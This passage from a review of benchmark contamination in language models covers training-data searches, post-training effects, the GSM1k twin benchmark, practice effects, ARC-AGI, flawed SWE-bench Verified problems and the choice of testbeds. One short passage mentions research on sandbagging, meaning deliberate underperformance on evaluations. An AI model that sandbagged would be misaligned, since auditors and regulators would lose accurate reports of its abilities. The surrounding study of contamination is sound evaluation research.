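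An auditor with access to the training data can avoid most of this guesswork. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work showing that methods that don't search the training data detect contamination poorly. They searched the pretraining data of two model families for text from 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH.

Even the results of a direct search depend on its settings. Singh and colleagues found that searches missed many leaks if they required matches of more than eight tokens or ignored text that occurred only once. Adding up all the short matches in an item can cause false alarms, because GSM8K questions contain stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the". Counting only the longest match generally worked better.

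They judged each search method by how much the flagged items seemed to help the model. If a model scores 60% on the whole benchmark and 55% on the items that were not flagged, the estimated gain is 5 points. As they point out, this is only a correlation. A search that happened to flag easy questions would also appear to find a large gain.

### Detection after post-training

Developers now put most models through extensive post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how this changes the effects of an earlier leak of test data. They continued pretraining four open models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test splits near the start of this training.

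The contaminated versions gained an advantage on the leaked benchmarks, but it had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' training splits, without any test items, and the advantage came back. It was above 2 points in nearly every comparison and reached 4 points in one.

After supervised fine-tuning, the extra advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. The contaminated models may therefore have learned something more general from the test items that only showed after reinforcement learning.

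No single gap in this experiment is very convincing. With 1,319 test questions and scores around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 3.7 points, even before allowing for random variation in training. The agreement across models and benchmarks is better evidence. It suggests that an auditor who tests a model only after pretraining could clear it too early, because a leak with no visible effect at that stage can still raise the released model's scores.

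Contamination can be hard to detect in a released model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that existing detectors often do little better than chance on models that reason at length before answering, and that further training can weaken the signs of contamination while leaving the inflated scores largely intact. A clean result for a current reasoning model is therefore weaker evidence that the model is uncontaminated than the same result for a model from 2023.

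### Writing a twin

Some benchmarks, such as HumanEval, have no training split to compare with. An auditor can instead commission new questions that match the old ones and see whether models do worse on them. Unlike comparing splits, which measures only familiarity with the wording, this directly measures the effect of contamination on scores.

GSM1k is a newly written counterpart to the GSM8K test split. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes how the data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems, and barred them from using language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a specified number of steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. After further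 checks, and after removing problems so that the answers matched GSM8K's in magnitude, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

A twin benchmark is useful only if it is as hard as the original. Scale AI showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

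The researchers also tested two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between each model's scores on the two sets. That check is weak because models of that age could hardly solve the problems. GPT-2 XL solved less than 1% of either set.

The table shows some of the results from the main test:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
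| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Even the models with the largest gaps solved many problems they could not have seen, so they had not merely memorized answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher on the twin, which suggests how far a score can move for reasons other than contamination.

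The wording of the prompt also affected the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B's gap fell from 5.4 points to 1.3, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL went from scoring 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K to scoring 6.4 points lower, as its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a gap found with only one prompt.

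The twin and the split comparison don't always agree. Both raised suspicions about Phi-2, but Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B had slightly negative 5-gram differences in the audit by Xu and colleagues, despite gaps of 5.4 and 4.3 points on GSM1k. Llama's gap may be largely due to the prompt, but Gemma's was still 3.6 points with the other prompt. The methods can disagree because they measure different things. A developer could create a gap on GSM1k without training on GSM8K, for example by repeatedly choosing the model version that scored best on GSM8K.

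The GSM1k researchers found some evidence that memorization contributed to the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test split tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps despite assigning the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the public training data.

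A gap near zero doesn't show that a model's training data was clean either. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* offers two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they were trained on the old ones. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large had no gap while smaller models from the same company did, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

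A twin also has to stay private, because once it is public it can end up in training data just as the original did. Scale AI withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%. To test closed models, the company had to send the questions to their developers' servers, so it kept a few extra problems in reserve in case the rest leaked.

Keeping the questions secret still doesn't help an auditor detect gains that carry over to new problems of the same kind. GPT-4's training data included material from the GSM8K training split, yet the model scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Anything it learned from that split about solving such problems would have helped on both. To find out whether such a gain extends beyond GSM8K-style questions, an auditor needs a control benchmark.

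## How practice on the task and wide adoption end scarcity

Once a benchmark becomes popular, training data for the skill it tests tends to stop being scarce. When people compare models by their scores, a higher score is worth money, so developers buy practice material or generate it with a stronger model, and researchers publish collections. In the extended payoff model, this lowers both the cost of raising the score honestly and the temptation to use test items. But the score then depends partly on how much practice each model has had, which readers of a leaderboard can't see.

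Developers seem to put effort into the areas where others compare them. LM Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. They may have been deliberately catching up, but progress may also be easier for a developer who is further behind.

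### GSM8K and MATH after April 2024

In April 2024, much of the available mathematics data came from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. Larger collections followed. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers test their models, Lambert cites NuminaMath, which has 860,000 competition problems with solutions, about 115 times as many as the MATH training split.

Some of the new data was contaminated. Lambert and the rest of the Tülu 3 team, who built an open model in 2024, found MATH items in NuminaMath.

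Hugging Face revised its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024 and gave contamination as one reason. In a passage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote, the leaderboard's creators suspected that some newer models had trained on "benchmark data or on data very similar to benchmark data". They singled out GSM8K, which some fine-tuning collections included. This complaint covers training on leaked test items, permitted use of a training split, and ordinary practice on similar problems, and only the first breaks the rules.

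Researchers later found that the Qwen models' benchmark scores rose during reinforcement learning even when they rewarded the models at random rather than for correct answers. Lambert thinks only contamination of the base model can explain this. But random rewards might also strengthen a way of working that the model had learned from ordinary mathematics, so the result is a reason to suspect contamination but doesn't prove it.

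Leading developers have largely moved to harder tests. The Tülu 3 team still used GSM8K and MATH in 2024, but according to Lambert, reasoning models then scored so close to the maximum on the old benchmarks that developers turned to recent AIME contests for mathematics. AIME has new problems every year, although past contests also end up in web crawls. The older benchmarks remain in use for smaller models and for research. The Olmo 3 team included MATH when it measured how much scores vary between runs, and *PostTrainBench* used GSM8K in 2026 to test how well agents could train small models.

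Training on a benchmark is less objectionable when the developer no longer reports scores on it. Lambert describes the GSM8K and MATH training splits as high-quality data and considers it rational for a lab to train on them if it doesn't track those scores. An auditor who finds signs of the GSM8K training split in a 2026 model therefore learns little about whether its developer wanted to inflate a score.

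### Giving every model the same practice

To measure how much of the rise in scores came from practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe training choices that amount to practice. For example, the Qwen and Olmo 1.7 teams put instructions and answers into their pretraining data, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering.

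Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for it:

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model's score stays at the level of random guessing, *r*, until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, and then rises at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. *θ* was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

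The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for three passes. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training splits of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more, presumably because newer ones had already had much of this practice.

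As a check, they created a similar gap using only older models, by fine-tuning copies of them on the practice material for one pass. The copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had beaten older ones. When they trained both groups further on that material, this gap closed too.

| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
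| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

Differences in practice on the task can change which models look best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing power at about the same rate. On MMLU, the adjustment moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and one model moved by 16.

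### Practice or contamination?

Newer models might also have done better because they had memorized test questions. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators can score both benchmarks in two ways. In the usual "cloze" method, the prompt contains the question without a list of options. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most likely one. In the multiple-choice method, the prompt also lists four lettered options, and the model has to pick one.

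| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | Lead in multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The questions and correct answers were the same under both methods, so a model that had memorized them should have had an advantage under both. But newer models had a significant lead only when they had to choose a letter. Similarly, when MMLU, which normally uses multiple choice, was given cloze scoring instead, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The researchers conclude that newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions but don't necessarily know more.

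This is strong evidence for MMLU but weaker for GSM8K, which has no multiple-choice format to remove. The practice material for GSM8K also came partly from the benchmark itself, through MetaMathQA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practicing grade-school mathematics in general from the effect of practicing problems closely related to GSM8K's own.

The equal scores after fine-tuning suggest that memorized test answers were not the main cause, because models that had memorized many answers should have kept a lead. But the newer models might have kept a small lead. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that leaked test items were typically worth 2 to 4 points after post-training, and the GSM8K estimate could easily miss an effect of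 that size.

The adjustment could also hide a real improvement. Suppose better pretraining data taught a newer model to reason about quantities, and the 600,000 practice examples then taught the older models the same skill. The gap would close, and a researcher using this method would attribute all of it to practice, even though the newer model had been better at the target skill. The researcher would need a control benchmark to distinguish this case from one where the newer model had only had more practice on the task.

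The results on harder benchmarks are mixed. On the most difficult MATH problems, the newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3 and remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material was too different from MATH, which uses many more typeset equations. That is plausible, but some of the lead may also have been real progress.

On two other benchmarks, practice seems to account for the whole lead. The lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA and from 1.5 to zero on MuSR. Hugging Face had chosen both for its revised leaderboard partly because it believed current models were not contaminated with them. Replacing a leaked benchmark with a fresh one therefore doesn't make scores comparable if the new one rewards the same kind of practice.

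Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think forbidding practice on the task would be futile. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and it became common. The researchers recommend giving every model the same practice before testing it. This is practical mainly for open models, and it takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the models in their study took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors.

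### Earlier evidence from release dates

Before that study, Li and Flanigan (*Task Contamination*, 2024) had found signs of practice by comparing dates. They tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 17 tasks, most of which involve sorting texts into categories. For each of these classification tasks, they checked whether a model beat the "majority baseline", the score it would get by always giving the most common label. Models beat it much more often on datasets that were already public when developers collected the models' training data. On tasks they could not have seen before, models rarely beat it by a significant margin.

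Li and Flanigan use "task contamination" to mean the presence of a task's training examples in pretraining data. Xu and colleagues call this leakage, and it need not involve test items. It matters because developers often advertise how well a model does a task from few or no examples, which is misleading if the model saw hundreds of examples in training.

The newer datasets might have been harder, so the researchers left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K. They also found no relationship between a dataset's release date and the accuracy of models given ordinary fine-tuning on it. They acknowledge that a comparison by date can reflect causes other than contamination. The samples were small, with only three or four newer datasets for the later models.

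One of those datasets, FOMC, shows how early use can create training data. Researchers released this set of central-bank texts after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 models, yet later versions of the models did well on it. The researchers had tested GPT-3 models on the task before publishing, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used the data from those experiments to update its models.

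The gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found reflects a change in how much developers prepared their models for the kind of task being tested. Release dates can't explain it, because almost all of the 56 models came out after both MMLU and GSM8K, so the older ones also had the opportunity to train on the benchmarks.

### Tasks that nobody has practiced

Some benchmark designers use scarcity in the opposite way from Xu and colleagues, choosing tasks with little training data so that a high score can't come from practice. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and official scores come from private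 tasks, so memorizing the public ones shouldn't help.

This worked well for several years. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. AI companies then adopted ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported scores on it in 2025 in the documents that accompany their models.

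Practice material also became available. Each task is unique, but a program can check answers, so a developer can automate the production of new tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a process in which a model invents tasks similar to the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. The developer can repeat this until the model has practiced on millions of tasks. If the private tasks are enough like the public ones, they will resemble something the model has already seen.

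The foundation believes that developers of leading models trained on large amounts of ARC-like data, by accident or design. As one piece of evidence, Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI assigns those colors to those numbers, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. The model had evidently met ARC material in training, which isn't surprising for public tasks that people have discussed since 2019. This doesn't show that Google generated more of them, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped.

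One way to test for overfitting is to change the format of the task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment that replaced the digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The puzzles didn't change, so the new symbols shouldn't affect a model that works from the pattern. The researchers concluded that models such as GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits, and that their normal scores overstate how well they handle such puzzles in general. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, which would lower scores even without overfitting.

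Generating many tasks doesn't guarantee useful practice. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes 91,193 synthetic training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, which has only 1,000 official training tasks. The synthetic input grids have a median of 750 cells, compared with 100 in the official set, and the output has the same shape as the input in 10.2% of synthetic pairs, compared with 65.9% of official ones. Versions of the open model Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned for ARC solved only 3 to 5 of 30 synthetic tasks, but 52 to 57 of the 172 test grids in the public evaluation set. There are now plenty of training tasks, but tasks that closely match the real ones may still be scarce.

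Even so, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The winning team in the 2025 competition, NVARC, reached 24% on the private tasks by combining synthetic tasks with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on December 4, 2026, and that the best reached 91.25%.

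### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation had already designed a successor that would be harder to practice for. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Only 25 games are public and 110 are private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are also deliberately unlike the public ones, so practicing on imitations of the public games should help less.

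The foundation also tries to keep systems prepared specially for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. It counts training on many synthetic games that resemble ARC-AGI-3's as "domain-specific overfitting", even if the developer never used an actual one. But the foundation doesn't control what companies train on, and it promises only to discount such gains as far as possible.

At launch, people could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scoring rule exaggerated this gap because a model's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency. A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, so it could finish many levels and still score close to zero.

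Scores then rose within months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official prompt, no special tools | 0.50% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what it can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7%, and an October 2026 EconoTimes article reports the higher score for the same model. Faisal reports the December result. The October row gives the date of the article, not necessarily of the test.

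We can't tell from these results how much the models had practiced on similar games. The setup alone makes a large difference, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra show. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 with no additional training. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories so that it could continue. The newer models may also be better at unfamiliar problems, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 soon rose, even though the benchmark was new and had few public examples.

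### What adoption does to the stakes

The more people use a benchmark, the more effort developers put into raising their scores on it. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it. The essay suggests that designers imagine training a model on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then ask what it still couldn't do. *PostTrainBench* is supposed to measure how well agents can do AI research, but the most promising strategy is to find a stronger model's reasoning online and train on it. An agent could become very good at that without being able to improve the strongest available model.

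One defense is to combine many tasks, so that a developer would have to train on many datasets to reach the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many by treating each dataset as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a dataset as bribing that voter. If the leaderboard uses the average score, the developer needs the fewest datasets by starting with those on which the model has the most to gain and continuing until the gains add up to the model's average deficit multiplied by the number of datasets on the leaderboard.

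Suppose a model is 10 points behind the leader on average across MMLU's 57 subjects. To catch up, it has to gain 570 points in total. If training adds 40 points on each of its weakest subjects, training on 15 of them is enough, since 15 × 40 = 600.

With real scores for 22 models on MMLU, the median model would need to train on 16 of the 57 subjects. This number depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines scores. Under mean win rate, a model's result on each subject is the share of models it matches or beats, so a large gain on one subject counts only for the number of competitors it overtakes. The median model would then need 44.5 subjects. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 13 tasks under the average score and 22 under mean win rate.

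The calculation assumes that a model gets a perfect score on every dataset it trains on, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. It also assumes that training on one dataset leaves scores on the others unchanged, which makes manipulation look harder. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised overall MMLU scores by training models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. A leaderboard that is hard to top by training on individual datasets may therefore be much easier to climb by training on the format they share. Switching to mean win rate wouldn't prevent that, because scores would improve on most of the subjects.

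### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that test items can keep their value even when data is plentiful. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 checked problems from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Each problem is a real bug or request from one of 12 public Python projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. Scores on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models.

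In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix could still fail.

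That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they really were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the record. Further progress would increasingly have to come from models that had seen the original fixes.

OpenAI found signs that models had been exposed to the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure added to any model's score.

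Scarcity can't explain this leak, since Python code is plentiful and the benchmark's problems came from popular public projects that developers would have wanted to train on anyway. More practice in Python would not have revealed the name of an unmentioned function, so on the flawed problems, knowing the original fix helped no matter how much legitimate data a developer had.

For now, OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI reports scores on the public part of the benchmark, so wide adoption would expose it to the same pressures. OpenAI also wants more tests that experts write privately, although they cost more to produce.

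## Choosing a testbed: trade-offs between scarcity, relevance and adoption

The best testbed depends on what a researcher wants to find out. An auditor looking for misuse needs a benchmark that developers report results on and had some reason to train on. An injection study needs a benchmark that was not already in the model's training data, because otherwise there is no clean version of the model to compare with. Someone measuring ability needs a benchmark that tests an important skill and gives developers as little reason as possible to misuse it. These needs conflict, so no benchmark is ideal for all three.

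Published criteria for choosing a benchmark differ with the study's purpose. Xu and colleagues, planning an audit, looked for benchmarks with two splits, scarce data, and wide interest. Spiesberger and colleagues, planning injections, considered whether they could generate new items of the same kind and easily write semantic duplicates. Both groups wanted well-known benchmarks on which models could still improve.

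### Adoption and the clean baseline

Auditors look for a widely adopted benchmark, but wide adoption is a problem for an injection study because a downloaded model may already have been trained on the benchmark's items.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers tested four open base models (pretrained but not post-trained) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

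By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leak rates of 96.3% on HumanEval, 85.4% on OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions) and 80.1% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had rates of 9.1%, zero and 0.8% on the same benchmarks. These rates are probably underestimates, because a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it.

Adding GSM8K items to the ERNIE model's training data would probably have little effect, since the model has already learned most of them. Spiesberger and colleagues partly dealt with this problem in their Qwen experiments by starting the clean and contaminated runs from the same model. Any earlier exposure then affects both runs, but it may also have reduced the gain they want to measure.

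Pretraining a model from scratch solves the problem, even for a famous benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with MATH, but only with very small models. *Hubble* (2025) provides larger, ready-made pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with benchmark items inserted in known amounts.

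The Hubble results also show the risk of relying on one testbed. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of an item raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contamination made the models worse at questions they had not seen. A researcher who used only PIQA would have reached a different conclusion about the effects of contamination than one who used only WinoGrande.

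### Scarcity and relevance

Scarce training data helps keep a benchmark uncontaminated when developers have no interest in scoring well on it, as with EsoLang-Bench. But if nobody needs the skill it tests, even an uncontaminated benchmark doesn't help much in judging whether a model is useful.

A popular benchmark can meet Xu and colleagues' criterion without being relevant to real-world applications. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to justify their choice of task by those applications, and found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

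Some skills are both scarce and important, such as translation into Bambara, which matters to the people who speak it, and graduate-level science, which matters to anyone who wants AI to help with research. For skills like these, the main obstacle is cost. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume that the cost of writing a test item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write it. Their supporting pay data come from micro1, which supplies expert labor and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the general point is still plausible.

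When a benchmark is relevant to regulation, a developer might prefer a low score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The paper's review of about 100 critiques includes work on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, which an auditor who looked only for inflated scores would miss.

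### Scarce skills and small tests

If items are expensive to write, tests tend to be small. EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems, the murder-mystery part of MuSR has 250 and GPQA has 448, compared with 1,319 in the GSM8K test split and 5,000 in that of MATH. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The model that Spiesberger and colleagues used scored 66% on MuSR before training. At that accuracy, the standard error on half of the benchmark (125 items) is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 125), or about 4.2 points. They report 3.0 points, which is the standard error for all 250 items. On a test with 1,319 items, it would be about 1.3 points.

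Test size matters most when comparing two models, since both scores contain error. If each model answered its own sample of questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores would be about 12 points with 125 items and 3.6 with 1,319. A jump of 21 points on MuSR would be detectable at either size, but the 2 to 4 points that Kocyigit and Yildirim found after post-training would fall within the margin of error on a test half the size of MuSR. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,300 items. MATH has that many, but most benchmarks for scarce skills are smaller.

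Researchers can compare two models more reliably by giving them the same questions and comparing their results item by item, because some questions are easy or hard for every model. Spiesberger and colleagues did this in their more realistic experiment and also sampled 20 answers to each question. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from a model's random choices, but it can't make 125 mysteries represent every mystery that could have been written.

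Programs can easily generate large tests, so a skill with scarce data needn't always have a small test. But the generated items may share a template, as MuSR's do.

### FictionalQA: a benchmark about things that never happened

The most extreme way to make data scarce is to test knowledge of invented events. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, built a dataset of this kind to study how models memorize text and facts. GPT-4o wrote all of it in stages:

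1. It wrote 100 short premises, or seeds, for events that never took place. Each prompt contained a year and some random words to increase variety. The instructions ruled out science fiction, because ordinary events would look more like real web text.
2. It expanded each seed into a sheet of invented people, places, dates and causes.
3. It turned each sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. That made 1,500 documents.
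4. It wrote five questions with short answers for each document, or 7,500 in all. One asks where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place. The answer is Lake Ypsilon.
5. It tried to answer every question with and without the document. The researchers kept only questions that it could not answer without the document, and removed exact repeats. This left 3,036.

The researchers also made a multiple-choice version. For each question, a smaller model picked plausible wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions.

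The dataset has several train/test splits. In the event split, two-thirds of the events go into training and the rest are held out completely. In the document split, the model sees something about every event, but some documents in each style are held out. In the style splits, the model might read about an event in every style except news.

The researchers then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, without showing them the questions. On the event split, the largest Llama model's accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events it had read about, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about events it had never encountered.

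Those gains are 13.4 and 12.9 points. Subtracting one from the other, as with the MuSR results, leaves only half a point attributable to knowledge of the particular events. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the fictional documents must have taught the model something. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that it mostly learned general patterns in the fictional material rather than individual facts.

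The multiple-choice format may be part of the explanation. Many of the wrong options were the wrong type of answer for the question, so a model could improve by learning which types of answer fit which questions. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option for nearly a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered something. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released another multiple-choice version intended to reduce this problem, but their reported experiments use the original.

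FictionalQA therefore guarantees that a model starts without the facts, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned them. It also has almost no relevance as a measure of ability. Its creators say it isn't a benchmark in the traditional sense, because the knowledge has no practical use, but recommend it for controlled studies of contamination. They leave open whether the effects would persist in a training run of trillions of tokens, where fictional documents might make up 0.0005% of the text instead of 5%.

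### How the published testbeds compare

The table compares testbeds that researchers have used, judged as of late 2026.

| Testbed | Splits | Outside data | Adoption | Relevance | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Training and test | Scarce in 2021, now plentiful | Former standard, still used for small models | Grade-school math | Auditing use of the training split |
| MATH | Training and test | Scarce at first, now plentiful | Former standard, still used in research | Competition math | Injection when pretraining from scratch |
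| MuSR | Researchers divide the items themselves | No duplicates found in the Olmo 3 data searched | Moderate | Reasoning about long stories | Injection into existing models |
| MBPP | Training and test | Very plentiful | Widely used for code | Short Python functions | Data-rich comparison |
| GPQA | One public split | Scarce, since experts write the questions | Widely used | Graduate-level science | Auditing leaks of test items |
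| FictionalQA | By event, document or style | None, apart from its own documents | Used only in research | Almost none | Injection with a controlled supply of data |
| FLORES | Development and test, no training split | Vast for some languages, tiny for others | Standard in translation | High for speakers of each language | Comparing scarce and plentiful data |

GPQA is a poor choice under Xu and colleagues' criteria because it has no training split to compare with. The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* doesn't need one, so auditors can now use GPQA. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of the questions in GPQA's main set.

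The lack of a separate training split can even cause contamination. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose pretraining data included paraphrased training splits from 25 benchmarks. GPQA's only split is labelled "train", and the paper discloses that the developers included it by accident. GPQA contamination therefore doesn't prove that a model's developers cheated.

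### What a search in the likeliest places can't show

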